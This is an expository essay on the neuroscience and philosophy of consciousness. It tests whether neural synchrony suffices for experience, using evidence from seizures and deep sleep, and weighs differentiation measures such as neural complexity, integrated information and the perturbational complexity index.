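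Fragmentation probably cannot be the whole explanation, though. In early sleep, the large waves bring many regions into their up states at about the same time. If communication depended only on shared up states, it should be easier then than later in the night, and people should be more likely to have experiences. Defenders of fragmentation could reply that regions in shared up states still fail to communicate, and Goldman and colleagues note that cells respond unreliably to input in states dominated by slow oscillations. But unreliable responses would be a second defect, in addition to fragmentation, and researchers would need to show that it is present in early sleep.

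### Deep sleep and seizures compared

Deep sleep most resembles temporal lobe seizures that impair awareness. In both, acetylcholine falls and the cortex shows up and down states, in which neurons alternate between firing and near silence. Deep sleep resembles absence seizures less closely, although they also alternate between firing and near silence.

| | Absence seizure | Deep sleep |
|---|---|---|
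| Cycles a second | 2.5 to 4 in children | About one or fewer |
| Main period of firing in each cycle | Tens of milliseconds | Several hundred milliseconds |
| Spread of the waves | Both hemispheres at once, uneven across regions | Usually fewer than half of recorded regions |
| Gamma synchrony | Not established | Mostly between neighbouring sites |

Epileptic activity also differs from sleep activity in the shape of its waves. In some of Nir and colleagues' patients, the slow waves that followed epileptic spikes between seizures rose 44 per cent more steeply than they fell, whereas ordinary sleep waves were symmetrical. Goldman and colleagues also describe epileptic networks as strongly synchronized and regular, with cell membranes that let through abnormally large currents.

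These differences make it hard to defend a synchrony theory against both counterexamples with a single explanation. Repeated silence explains the loss of experience better in absence seizures than in sleep, while fragmented timing explains it better in sleep, because the discharge of an absence seizure keeps both hemispheres synchronized. A defender can explain each state differently, but must then identify something a conscious brain needs that both silence and fragmentation take away.

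## Unresponsiveness, amnesia and absence of experience

Every explanation of how seizures and deep sleep abolish consciousness assumes that they do, as premise 3 of the argument states. No instrument records experience directly, so doctors and experimenters infer its absence when people don't respond or don't report any experience. But a conscious person can also fail to respond and fail to report an experience.

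### Four conditions that look alike

A child who stares and does not answer may hear the question but be unable to respond. In the extreme case, complete locked-in syndrome, patients are conscious but cannot move at all. The child may instead be experiencing something else, as in a dream, and not attend to the question. She may hear the question, think about it and forget it within a minute. Or she may have no experience at all. Premise 3 requires this last condition, but an observer may not be able to distinguish it from the other three.

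Estimates of how often patients are conscious under general anaesthesia depend heavily on the test used. In *Consciousness Among Delta Waves*, Frohlich, Toker and Monti estimate that it happens in 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of operations, judging by what patients remember afterwards. The figure is far higher when judged by whether patients respond to instructions after receiving the anaesthetic. Evidently, some patients can follow an instruction and later not remember it.

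Each of the usual tests measures some mixture of abilities:

| Test | What it measures | Why a conscious person might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button for every letter on a screen | Simple responding | She cannot start the movement |
| Pressing only for one chosen letter | Responding and sustained attention | Her attention wanders |
| Answering questions or obeying commands | Hearing, understanding and responding | She cannot speak or move |
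| Recalling a word spoken during the episode | Attention and memory | She heard the word but did not store it |
| Describing the experience afterwards | Memory and the ability to describe it | She has forgotten it |

Two patients can have the same score on a combined scale like that of Arthuis and colleagues for different reasons. Asking the person for a description is the only test in the table that is about experience itself. Its main weakness is that the person may forget the experience before being asked.

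People can also pass some of these tests without experiencing anything. Sleepwalkers move around while apparently unconscious, so simple or repetitive actions are weak evidence of experience.

### Absence seizures that spare performance

Guo, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Mechanism of impaired consciousness in absence seizures*, recorded 1,032 seizures in 39 children and adolescents at Yale, using EEG and functional MRI. Letters appeared on a screen once a second, and participants pressed a button for every letter in the easier task and only for an X in the harder one. On the easier task, correct responses fell from 83 per cent between seizures to 58 per cent during them, and on the harder task they fell from 84 to 36 per cent.

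In most seizures, though, the child performed either almost normally or very poorly. The researchers called a seizure "spared" if the child responded correctly to more than 75 per cent of the targets, and "impaired" if she responded to fewer than 25 per cent. They analysed 139 spared and 160 impaired seizures, and the same child could have both kinds.

The spared seizures still produced very large waves. Over the front of the head, power at 2.5 to 4 cycles a second rose to an average of 25 times its pre-seizure level in spared seizures and 50 times in impaired ones. Waves with 25 times the power are about five times as high. A child can therefore go on doing a task while her EEG shows a large spike-wave discharge, so the discharge alone does not prove that she is unconscious.

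Impaired seizures had larger waves from the start, which suggests that greater synchrony may go with greater impairment. But the EEG comparison used 30 spared seizures from five patients and 26 impaired ones from eight, and only three patients had both kinds, so some of the difference could be between patients rather than between seizures. Functional MRI signals were also larger in impaired seizures, but this difference was not statistically significant among the 11 patients who had both kinds in the scanner.

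Children scored 23 percentage points lower on the harder task, but they should do equally badly on both if a seizure simply switches experience off. Perhaps some seizures weaken attention but leave a child able to notice a letter and press a button. Or, because the letters came once a second, the child may have kept tapping in rhythm without experiencing them. Good performance on the harder task is better evidence of experience, because picking out an X requires telling letters apart. The same doubt applies to McCafferty and colleagues' rats, which kept licking in about 5 per cent of seizures, because licking is also rhythmic.

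Patients' reports of what they experienced would be more relevant to premise 3, but the Yale tasks measured only button presses. Children often do not notice that they have had an absence, and find out from other people or from having missed part of a conversation. Such a gap would be expected whether the child experienced nothing or experienced something and forgot it. Because recovery takes only seconds, an experimenter could ask the child immediately after each discharge what was last on her mind, as sleep researchers already do when they wake people.

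### What people report when woken from deep sleep

Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm*, studied seven people over 44 nights. They woke each person with an alarm every 15 to 30 minutes and asked what had last been going through their mind, counting any mental activity, even a single thought. On average, people could describe an experience after 42 per cent of awakenings from stage N2, the lighter non-REM sleep that fills much of the night, and after 23 per cent from stage N3, or deep sleep.

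People had been conscious before some of the remaining awakenings. After 33 per cent of alarms across all stages, they said they had been experiencing something but could not remember what, and after 22 per cent they said they had experienced nothing. So when people had nothing to describe, they attributed this to forgetting about 60 per cent of the time.

Even researchers can miss this distinction. *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* says that people report unconsciousness after 58 per cent of awakenings from N2 and 77 per cent from N3. These figures are exactly 100 minus 42 and 100 minus 23, so the paper appears to count forgotten experiences as unconsciousness.

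Wong, Herzog and colleagues (2025) describe the largest collection of such reports in *A dream EEG and mentation database*, which combines 20 datasets. Only 64 of the awakenings they classified were from deep sleep. People described an experience after 31 of these, had forgotten the content after seven, and reported no experience after 26 (41 per cent). With so few awakenings, the true rate of "no experience" reports could easily be anywhere from 29 to 53 per cent.

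In the database, people with nothing to describe said they had forgotten an experience 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent in the 2013 study. The seven people in that study had practised reporting at home for two weeks, which may have made them more alert to traces of a forgotten experience. If so, some people in the database who reported no experience may have had one and forgotten it.

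These studies show that people woken from deep sleep often describe experiences, so premise 3 is false as a general claim. The argument has to rely on the occasions when they report none.

### Telling forgotten experience from none

Siclari, Baird and colleagues (2017), in *The neural correlates of dreaming*, looked for a difference in brain activity between sleep in which people had an experience but forgot it and sleep in which they had none. They recorded sleepers with 256 electrodes. One experiment had 32 people and 233 awakenings, and another had seven trained people and 815 awakenings. They chose the 32 because each had reported both an experience and no experience in non-REM sleep on the same night, so this group cannot be used to estimate how common each report is.

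The researchers compared recordings from the last 20 seconds of sleep before each alarm. At the back of the brain, slow activity at 1 to 4 cycles a second was weaker before reports of an experience, whether remembered or forgotten, than before reports of none. It did not differ significantly between remembered and forgotten experiences. If people who reported no experience had merely forgotten one, their slow activity should have been as weak as it was before reports of a forgotten experience, but it was stronger.

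In a third experiment, a computer monitored seven sleepers and woke them when activity at the back of the brain crossed a threshold. It was right in 33 of its 36 predictions of an experience and 21 of its 26 predictions of no experience.

One problem is that slow waves might make people forget more thoroughly. Someone who wakes from especially deep sleep could lose even the impression of having experienced something. She would then report no experience, and her recording would show strong slow activity, even though she had been conscious.

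The result is also in dispute. Frohlich, Toker and Monti mention a later replication attempt, with blinded analysis, that did not support it. *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet* notes partial replications but argues that repeatedly waking people gives unreliable results. *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, a review of awakening studies, reports no consensus on the neural correlates of dreaming.

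Wong and colleagues trained a computer to distinguish EEG recordings that preceded reports of experience from those that preceded reports of none. Given one non-REM recording of each kind, it would identify the one that preceded a report of experience about 59 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. The method used only three electrodes, which may partly explain its poor performance. For now, an EEG cannot confirm that a sleeper who reports no experience had none.

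### Whether dreamless sleep is always unconscious

The philosopher Evan Thompson argues that researchers are too quick to treat dreamless sleep as unconscious. He draws on a debate in classical Indian philosophy about a person who wakes and says that she slept peacefully and knew nothing. Philosophers of the Advaita Vedānta school held that she is remembering her sleep, and that she must have had some form of awareness during it because people cannot remember what they never experienced. Their opponents in the Nyāya school replied that she infers this about her sleep, for example from feeling rested and having no memories of the night.

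The Nyāya reply seems right about ordinary cases. Someone who wakes with no memory of the past several hours can infer that she slept, just as she can infer from a wet street that it rained. This defeats the argument that she must have been aware while asleep, but leaves open whether she was.

Jennifer Windt, Tore Nielsen and Thompson developed a more detailed view in *Does Consciousness Disappear in Dreamless Sleep?* (2016). They count an experience as a dream only if the sleeper feels present in a world. By this definition, dreamless sleep can include isolated images, thoughts and bodily sensations, and perhaps experiences with no content, which some meditators report.

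Part of this disagreement is about the word "dream". The sleep researchers in Wisconsin asked about any mental activity, so a person who reported an isolated image or a thought counted as having had an experience. Experiences without content are harder to detect, because someone asked what was last going through her mind could honestly answer "nothing" after an episode of bare awareness.

Someone who thinks synchrony produces consciousness by binding features together would get little help from bare awareness, which has no features to bind. Engel and colleagues thought that all conscious perception involves binding, so they could not appeal to such experiences.

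The usual reply to Thompson and his colleagues is that after some awakenings people report no experience of any kind, and that these reports are enough for the argument against synchrony. Not all of them have to be accurate. If each of the 26 "no experience" reports from deep sleep in the database had a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance that all 26 were wrong would be only about 6 per cent.

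But the errors may not be independent. If sleepers are always conscious but sometimes forget everything on waking, then all 26 reports are wrong for the same reason. This is possible, but people described an experience after nearly half of the awakenings from deep sleep, so forgetting would have to be complete after some awakenings and slight after others. Differences in the depth of sleep might explain that variation, but this explanation would need independent evidence. Without such evidence, the simpler explanation is that some of the people who reported no experience had none.

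### Awake with large slow waves

Children with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, have large slow EEG waves while plainly awake. They have severe intellectual disability and most cannot speak, but they act purposefully. In earlier work, Frohlich, Bird and colleagues (2020) had found that these children's waking EEG power at 2.8 cycles a second was more than ten times that of typically developing children. In *High-voltage, diffuse delta rhythms coincide with wakeful consciousness and complexity*, the researchers asked whether anything else in the EEG distinguished waking from sleep.

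The researchers compared waking and sleeping recordings from 35 children aged about one to eleven. One of their measures of complexity was how hard the signal is to compress, because a signal with more distinct patterns is harder to compress. The waking signals were more complex, even when the researchers compared the waking periods that had the strongest slow waves to the parts of sleep they thought least likely to contain dreams. The difference remained after they adjusted for the power of the slow waves.

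This comparison has several weaknesses. A technician judged by watching whether each child was asleep, and the researchers could not identify sleep stages. They chose the supposedly dreamless periods based on slow and fast activity at the back of the brain, which relied on the disputed finding about dreams. Higher complexity may also reflect being awake rather than having experiences. *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage* used a similar measure on 99 awakenings from N2 sleep and found no significant difference between reports of dreams and reports of no experience.

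The children's behaviour is better evidence of consciousness than the complexity of their EEG. A child who reaches for a toy and laughs is almost certainly having experiences. Large, widespread slow waves on the scalp therefore do not prove unconsciousness, and premise 3 needs evidence beyond a sleeper's slow waves or a patient's spike-wave discharge. Frohlich and colleagues also cite a case closer to absence epilepsy, in which widespread spike-wave activity continued for nine years without behavioural change or intellectual decline.

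It is less clear that these children's brains are unusually synchronous. Other researchers measured coherence, or how consistently signals at different electrodes are related, and found that at these slow frequencies it was similar in children with Angelman syndrome and typically developing children. Frohlich and colleagues suggest that cells are strongly synchronized within each of many small patches of cortex, while the cells around these patches can act independently. A minority of cells could then dominate the EEG because their currents are aligned.

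If this is right, Angelman syndrome shows that people can be conscious while slow activity is strongly synchronized within patches of cortex. But it leaves open whether someone can be conscious when slow activity is synchronized across most of the cortex, so it does not refute the upper limit on synchrony that Bartolomei and Naccache proposed.

It also does not refute the argument that synchrony is not sufficient for consciousness, because these children are conscious. Their slow synchrony gives no reason to think that it produces consciousness, because they are awake and much else in their brains is working.

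### How much of the argument survives

The argument still works if people lack experience during only some seizures and some periods of deep sleep. Anyone who claims that synchrony is enough for consciousness must deny that a person has ever lacked experience while their brain was at least as synchronous as when awake.

Deep sleep offers the better evidence that such episodes occur, because experimenters ask about experience immediately after waking people. Reports of no experience also tend to come when sleep is most synchronous. In the 2013 study by Siclari and colleagues, reports of no experience from N2 and N3 came earlier in the night than descriptions of experiences. Nir and colleagues found that widespread slow waves were more common in early sleep. This match is encouraging, but it is indirect because the two findings come from different people.

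The evidence that experience stops is weaker for absence seizures. Impaired performance and a gap in memory make it plausible, but a child who remained conscious, could not respond and then forgot the episode would show the same signs. Some absence seizures probably involve no experience, but researchers have not identified which ones.

The argument is fairly strong against the claim that slow synchrony is enough for consciousness, but weaker against the claim that gamma synchrony is. In 2017 experiments by Siclari and colleagues, activity at 20 to 50 cycles a second was weaker before reports of no experience than before reports of dreams. A gamma theorist can say that the sleepers had no experience because they had too little gamma synchrony. The researchers measured power, not synchrony, so their recordings neither establish nor rule out this explanation.

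Epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes could provide a better test. Researchers would wake them from deep sleep, immediately ask what they had been experiencing, and compare gamma synchrony just before each awakening with synchrony between the same sites in quiet waking. If synchrony was as strong before reports of no experience as in quiet waking, the gamma theorist would have to reject those reports or accept that gamma synchrony is not sufficient for consciousness.

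## Differentiation: how many distinct states a coordinated system can take

Synchrony may still have a role in consciousness even if seizures and deep sleep can be both synchronous and unconscious. One can hold, as Bartolomei and Naccache do, that coordination between neurons supports consciousness only if the brain can still enter a great many distinct states, and that a brain in a seizure repeats the same states too much.

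In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) argues for the differentiation requirement by comparing a person with a photodiode, a simple light sensor. Both face a screen. When it lights up, the person says "light" and the photodiode beeps. The photodiode has only two states, so its beep rules out one alternative. The person could have seen any frame of any film, so seeing plain light rules out an enormous number of alternatives. Tononi thinks this difference is part of the reason the person has an experience and the photodiode presumably does not.

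A large repertoire of states is not enough for consciousness. A camera chip with a million on/off photodiodes can enter 2^1,000,000 states, and nobody thinks it is conscious. Tononi's explanation is that the photodiodes do not affect one another, so the chip has differentiation without integration. The camera would work as before if someone cut the chip into a million pieces, whereas cutting the connections between the two halves of a person's brain has drastic effects.

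These comparisons rely on the intuition that photodiodes and cameras have no experiences, and they do not prove that a large repertoire is necessary. But they do answer a problem for binding theories, which is that an experience of pure blue contains nothing to bind. On Tononi's view, that experience is still one of a vast number the person could have had.

*Are we ever aware of concepts?* traces Tononi's proposal, known as integrated information theory, to the dynamic core hypothesis he developed with Edelman. Both theories are compatible with the conclusion drawn from seizures and sleep, that synchrony is not enough for consciousness. On both, synchrony is at most a sign of integration, and consciousness is lost because the repertoire of states shrinks, integration is lost, or both. To test this explanation, researchers need a way to measure integration and the size of the repertoire.

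### Neural complexity

Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed such a measure in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994). They designed it to be low when a system's parts are completely independent or completely dependent, and high when small groups of parts are fairly independent but the system as a whole is not.

The measure is based on entropy, H, which expresses uncertainty about a system's state in bits. If a system has M equally likely states, its entropy is log₂ M, so a coin toss has 1 bit and the roll of a die about 2.59. The mutual information between two groups of units, A and B, is the amount that knowing the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other:

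MI(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(AB)

To calculate the neural complexity of a system with n units, a researcher takes every possible group of k units, works out the mutual information between that group and all the remaining units, and averages the results. She does this for each group size from one unit to half the system, and adds up the averages:

C = Σ (from k = 1 to n/2) of the average MI(group of k units; the rest)

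*Psychedelics as a treatment for disorders of consciousness* reports that Tononi and Edelman expected neural complexity to be high during conscious awareness.

### Four systems of eight units

A small example shows what the measure rewards. Suppose that a system has eight units, each either on or off, and that all the states it can enter are equally likely. The units could be arranged in at least four ways:

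| System | States | Correlated pairs, out of 28 | Neural complexity | Least information lost by cutting it in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight independent units | 256 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Eight identical units | 2 | 28 | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| Four separate pairs of identical units | 16 | 4 | 7.1 bits | 0 bits |
| Four free units and four parity units | 16 | 0 | 9.6 bits | 1 bit |

As in the camera chip, no group of the independent units carries any information about the rest, so the complexity is 0 even though the system can take 256 states.

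The identical units are an exaggerated model of a seizure, since they are all on or all off together. Any group of them has 1 bit of entropy, as do the remaining units and the whole system, so the mutual information between the group and the rest is always 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Adding this up for groups of one, two, three and four units gives the eight-unit system a complexity of 4 bits. This is low only compared with the upper limit for eight on/off units, which is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 bits because a group of k units cannot share more than k bits with the rest. The gap is much wider in larger systems. A hundred identical units would have a complexity of 50 bits, compared with a limit of 1,275.

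In the system of four pairs, the mutual information equals the number of pairs that the division separates. The averages for groups of one, two, three and four units are 1, 1.71, 2.14 and 2.29 bits, which add up to about 7.1. But if the division puts two whole pairs on each side, the mutual information between the sides is zero, because the system is really four independent systems.

In the last system, units A, B, C and D are free to be on or off. Each of the other four, the parity units, is on when an odd number of three particular free units are on, and each depends on a different three. One depends on A, B and C, for example, and another on A, B and D. Knowing A alone does not help predict the first parity unit, because its state also depends on B and C. No two units in the system are correlated, and any three are independent of one another. But the state of any unit follows from the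 states of the other seven, so the system cannot be divided without losing information. The averages are 1, 2, 3 and 3.6 bits, for a total of 9.6.

Neural complexity needs to be combined with a separate test of integration, because the four pairs score much higher than the identical units even though they do not form a single system. The dynamic core hypothesis includes such a test, which compares how strongly the members of a group depend on one another with how strongly they depend on everything outside the group. Each pair would count as a separate cluster, because its two members share 1 bit with each other and nothing with the other pairs.

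The parity system is a bigger problem for synchrony theories because it is both integrated and differentiated but has no pairwise synchrony. A phase-locking value, or any other measure that compares two signals at a time, would miss its organization completely. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* similarly connects neural complexity with synergy, the information that a group of variables carries jointly but none of its smaller parts carries.

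Researchers often simplify the calculation by assuming that signals follow a bell curve. The entropies then depend only on how strongly each pair of signals varies together. For the parity system, in which no two signals vary together, the simplified calculation gives a complexity of 0 instead of 9.6.

The cortex is probably not much like the parity system. Neurons add up their inputs, which tends to create at least weak correlations between pairs, and Goldman and colleagues describe recordings in which links between pairs of cells explained firing patterns during wakefulness well. But the parity example shows that a system can have either pairwise synchrony or differentiated integration without the other.

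### Integrated information and its problems

Tononi's 2004 theory makes indivisibility part of the measure. To find a system's integrated information, Φ, a researcher would do the following:

1. Divide the system into two parts, A and B.
2. Replace A's outputs with random noise, so that A sends every possible pattern of signals to B, and work out how much information B's responses carry about those patterns.
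3. Do the same from B to A, and add the two results.
4. Repeat this for every possible division, and find the one across which the parts affect each other least, after allowing for their sizes. Φ is the total for that division.

Φ is calculated by injecting noise into one part of a system and measuring the effect on another, so it depends on what the parts could do to each other, whereas neural complexity depends on what they are actually doing. Φ is low if one part hardly affects the other, and also if it always has the same effect. Suppose that during a seizure, any activity in the left hemisphere sets off the same discharge in the right. The hemispheres would be strongly connected and highly synchronous, but Φ would be low. Integrated information theory can therefore treat a seizure as unconscious even though it is synchronous.

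In *Theories and measures of consciousness*, Seth, Izhikevich and colleagues (2006) examined neural complexity, Φ and causal density, which is the share of possible influences between a system's parts that can be detected statistically. They concluded that no single measure captures everything relevant about conscious neural systems, and that all three have practical limitations.

Their most damaging example for Φ is a network in which every unit receives the same weighted sum of all the outputs. Each output is +1 or −1, and the weights are 2, 4, 8 and so on. In a network of eight units, the last weight exceeds all the others combined, so the last unit's output determines the sign of the sum. Within two steps, the units all settle at +510 or all settle at −510. Left to itself, the network is perfectly synchronous and has only two final states, like the eight identical units. Yet its Φ is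 8 bits, and adding more units raises Φ without limit. This happens because every combination of noisy outputs produces a different sum, so the units that receive the sum can distinguish all the combinations.

If a researcher describes the same network by its outputs, so that each unit is either positive or negative, Φ never exceeds 2 bits, however large the network is, even though the network behaves identically under both descriptions. Continuous quantities make the problem worse. Two oscillators locked in the same phase would have an infinite Φ, because a phase can take infinitely many values. The 2004 definition therefore gives some very synchronous systems a high score, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use it to show that synchronous systems are unconscious.

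Tononi and his colleagues have revised the definition several times since 2004, so these examples do not necessarily count against later versions. The theory is still controversial, and *Illuminating consciousness* notes that critics have called it unfalsifiable and even pseudoscience. But a person can think consciousness needs both integration and differentiation without accepting that it is identical to integrated information, or that any formula measures it exactly.

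### The brain's response to a magnetic pulse

Experimenters can't send every possible pattern of signals through half of a person's brain, but they can disturb one patch of cortex and see what happens elsewhere. They hold a coil against the scalp and deliver a magnetic pulse of about a millisecond, which induces a current in the tissue below and makes neurons fire. The pulse bypasses the eyes, the ears and the thalamus, so a weak response cannot be due to blocked sensory input.

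*Eyes Open on Sleep and Wake* describes a 2005 study in which Massimini's group stimulated the right premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, while recording the EEG during waking and sleep. In waking people, the stimulated area first responded at 20 to 35 cycles a second, and slower waves followed as activity spread to connected areas. In non-REM sleep, the first response was stronger but died out quickly and did not spread.

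This result points to a loss of integration more than a loss of differentiation. If the sleeping cortex were simply too tightly coupled, the pulse should have spread widely. Some other responses in sleep are closer to what we would expect from a cortex with fewer available states. Boly and colleagues describe the responses to pulses in non-REM sleep as stereotyped, and contrast them with responses in minimally conscious patients, which vary from one pulse to the next, last longer and spread widely.

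In 2013, Adenauer Casali, Massimini and others combined the two properties in one number, the perturbational complexity index. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* explains the calculation. The researchers record the EEG for 300 milliseconds after each pulse and estimate which parts of the cortex produced it. They then make a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment, and enter a 1 wherever the response is statistically significant and a 0 everywhere else. They measure how hard the grid is to compress, then scale the result.

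A response that stays near the coil fills little of the grid, so the grid compresses easily and the score is low. According to *‘Consciousnessoids’*, a paper on lab-grown brain tissue, a response that involves many areas in the same way also scores low, because it is large but simple. Only a response that spreads widely and differs from place to place scores high. The index therefore avoids neural complexity's error with the four separate pairs, because a disturbance in one pair would never reach the other three.

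A low score is nevertheless ambiguous. In *Segregated brain state during hypnosis*, a score of 0 indicates a completely integrated system, but a cortex whose areas did not communicate at all would also score close to 0. Anyone who attributes unconsciousness to excessive synchrony therefore has to check whether the responses themselves are uniform or confined to one place.

The index has done well as a marker of consciousness. Casali's group found values of 0.19 to 0.31 in vegetative patients, who open their eyes but show no signs of awareness, and 0.32 to 0.49 in minimally conscious patients, who show some. Researchers usually treat values below 0.31 as a sign of unconsciousness. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* cites growing evidence that the index also distinguishes waking from non-REM sleep and from unconsciousness under anaesthesia.

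Vegetative patients have their eyes open for much of the day, so sleep alone can't explain their low scores. Experiments with ketamine help separate consciousness from responsiveness. In 2015, Simone Sarasso and colleagues found that the index stayed high in people who did not respond under ketamine but described vivid dreams afterwards, and fell in people who had nothing to report after propofol or xenon. Those who reported nothing may have forgotten their experiences, but the index does more than detect whether a person can respond.

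It is less clear why the responses become simple. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* reproduced the index in rats, using electrical pulses inside the brain. The index fell sharply under general anaesthesia, and the results suggested that brief, sleep-like silences of the neurons prevented complex responses. If so, the sleeping brain loses its range of responses because neurons stop firing when a complex response needs them, whether or not neurons in distant regions stop together. The experiments therefore support the view that consciousness needs complex interactions, but they do not show that too much synchrony prevents those interactions.

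There is even less evidence on seizures. Boly and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had data on whether the brain responds to pulses in a stereotyped way during seizures that abolish consciousness. The experiment is difficult because researchers normally average the responses to a hundred or more pulses, delivered a second or more apart, while an absence seizure may last ten seconds. Magnetic pulses can also occasionally provoke a seizure, though doctors could instead deliver electrical pulses through electrodes already implanted in some epilepsy patients.

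Measures of spontaneous activity would avoid this difficulty. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity* reports that, in a computer model of the whole brain, the conditions that made responses to a pulse complex also made spontaneous activity more varied. It also reports that suitable measures of spontaneous activity could help to tell waking from anaesthesia in recordings from people. This makes it reasonable to look for a loss of differentiation in ordinary recordings of seizures, provided that researchers can tell a varied but coordinated signal from noise.

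### Counting synchronized pairs

The pulse experiments do not measure synchrony, but Guevara Erra, Mateos and colleagues (2016) tried to connect it directly to differentiation in *Towards a statistical mechanics of consciousness*. They proposed that the waking brain has the amount of synchrony that allows the largest number of connection patterns.

They calculated the phase-locking value between every pair of sensors, and counted a pair as connected if its value was above a threshold. If p of the N possible pairs are connected, the number of ways to choose which pairs those are is

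C = N! / (p! (N − p)!)

They called the natural logarithm of this number, ln C, the entropy. Ten electrodes, for example, form 45 pairs. If 22 pairs are connected, the entropy is ln C(45, 22), or about 29. If 40 are connected, it is about 14, and if all 45 are connected, it is 0, because there is only one way to connect every pair. Too little synchrony lowers the entropy just as too much does, so five connected pairs also give about 14.

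The study used recordings from nine people, four with seizures and five during sleep. Entropy was close to its maximum when they were awake with their eyes open, and lower during generalized seizures and deep sleep. In generalized seizures it fell because more pairs were connected. One patient with temporal lobe epilepsy stayed responsive for the first ten seconds of a seizure, when entropy was similar to its value between seizures. Entropy fell after the seizure generalized and the patient stopped responding. In REM sleep, when people often dream, it was usually close to its waking value.

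The method itself produces much of this pattern, even though the results seem to be exactly what the differentiation view predicts. In any system, the formula gives its highest value when half of the pairs are connected. The researchers set each person's threshold at the average synchrony during eyes-open waking. Roughly half of the pairs will usually be above the average, so eyes-open waking was bound to have close to the highest entropy. Any state with noticeably more or less synchrony would then have lower entropy. At eight cycles a second, entropy during sleep sometimes fell because synchrony was lower than in waking.

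This could also explain the study's strangest result, that entropy was much lower when people closed their eyes, and sometimes as low as in the deepest sleep. Closing the eyes changes the brain's rhythms but does not make anyone unconscious. Guevara Erra and colleagues suggest that their measure may reflect both consciousness and how well the brain is set up to process sensory information. That is reasonable, but it means that low entropy is not good evidence of unconsciousness.

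The researchers acknowledge the problem with the threshold. They also tried a threshold taken from randomized versions of the signals, and got similar results because the randomized signals were about as synchronous as the waking brain. This does not help much, because the new threshold gives the highest entropy to random signals, and that similarity in synchrony implies that the average synchrony they measured in waking was not much greater than chance.

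Another problem is that the formula counts every pattern that a given number of connections would allow, whether or not the brain enters it. A brain that kept the same 22 pairs connected for an hour would have an entropy of 29 throughout, although it would lack the changing membership that the dynamic core hypothesis requires.

Guevara Erra and colleagues also scored how hard the list of connected and unconnected pairs was to compress, which depends on the pattern as well as the number of connections. The score was lower during seizures in three of the four patients and unchanged in the fourth, whose seizures did not fully generalize. In scalp recordings from one of the five sleepers, it was 1.07 both in waking and in the deepest sleep. Physics World's *Consciousness is tied to ‘entropy’, say researchers* (2016) reports that the group did no statistical analysis, partly because the results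 varied so much, and that the physicist Peter McClintock, who was not involved, wanted to see the results confirmed in more people.

A later study by the same group, *Consciousness as a global property of brain dynamic activity* (Mateos, Wennberg and colleagues, 2017), comes closer to measuring the repertoire. It used recordings from 27 people to track how the pattern of connected pairs changed over time, with a one-second window. Its measure is 0 if the pattern never changes, low if the same few patterns recur in the same order, and high if new patterns keep appearing.

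This complexity fell in seizures and in two patients in coma. One patient's seizure began in the frontal lobe and generalized about 30 seconds later, when the patient lost consciousness. Complexity at five cycles a second dropped only after the seizure generalized. In deep sleep, though, complexity was consistently lower than in waking only at low frequencies. Mateos and colleagues attribute the high values at other frequencies to unconscious processing during sleep, and concede that their measures may reflect healthy brain dynamics more than consciousness.

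The measure also has the same weakness as a count of the camera's states, because a high score does not show that the regions affect one another. A one-second window contains only five cycles of a 5 Hz rhythm, so phase-locking values vary a good deal by chance, and each chance variation can create a new pattern. The drop in the score during seizures is more informative, because it suggests that the patterns became more persistent or repetitive.

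In 2024, Perez Velazquez, Mateos and colleagues turned the idea into a general theory in *Unifying biophysical consciousness theories with MaxCon*. They claim to describe necessary and sufficient conditions for consciousness, based on maximizing the number of configurations of connections that the brain's anatomy and surroundings allow. This is another claim of sufficiency, now about the variety of connections instead of the amount of synchrony, and it needs better evidence than the pair counts provide. A person resting with closed eyes is a counterexample to the claim that near-maximal entropy, as the 2016 study measured it, is necessary for consciousness.

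### A seizure that seemed more complex than waking

If consciousness depends on a large repertoire of states, seizures that abolish it should be less differentiated than waking. O Nualláin and Doris claim the opposite, based on their recordings from one patient's brain. A single waveform accounted for less of the variation during the seizure than during waking or sleep, and they concluded that the seizure had the highest entropy of the three states "by a long way". They also cite a study by Christophe Jouny and colleagues, which found that signal complexity increases early in partial seizures.

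Their analysis measures how much the signals differ from one another, but Tononi also requires integration. If the 64 electrodes had recorded unrelated noise of equal strength, the best-fitting waveform would have accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation, and the noise would have counted as far more complex than any of the patient's recordings. A seizure that divided the cortex into a few regions, each with its own rhythm, would also look more complex than waking by this method. It would resemble the four separate pairs, which have more states than the identical units but less integration.

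The seizure activity was not especially varied in any case. Two waveforms together accounted for 93 per cent of its variation, so most of what the 64 electrodes recorded was a mixture of two signals. The figure for waking was 99 per cent, which would make waking activity even less varied. It seems more likely that the analysis missed most of the brain's variety than that a waking person has almost none.

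Jouny's result is harder to dismiss, but it concerns the early part of partial seizures, when many patients are still aware. El Youssef and colleagues found that signals became simpler mainly in seizures that profoundly impaired awareness. This is better evidence than a single recording, although it does not test integration either. A seizure would weaken the differentiation view if the patient had no experience while her cortex remained as integrated and differentiated as in waking. Neither O Nualláin and Doris nor Jouny's group has shown such a seizure.

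### Whether synchrony has been rescued or replaced

O Nualláin and Doris also say that Tononi means to replace theories of gamma synchrony, and they are right. This raises an objection to calling differentiation a refinement of those theories. If consciousness depends on integration and differentiation, and a system like the one with parity units can have both without any pairwise synchrony, then synchrony no longer seems to be part of the explanation.

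A defender can reply that real brains use synchrony to become integrated, even if other systems might become integrated in other ways. Tononi gives synchrony a role on a small scale. He suggests that Φ might be higher if a researcher treats small columns of closely connected neurons as the units, since a column whose neurons fire together may have more effect on the rest of the brain. Synchrony within columns would then increase integration, but the brain would have fewer possible states if all the columns synchronized with one another.

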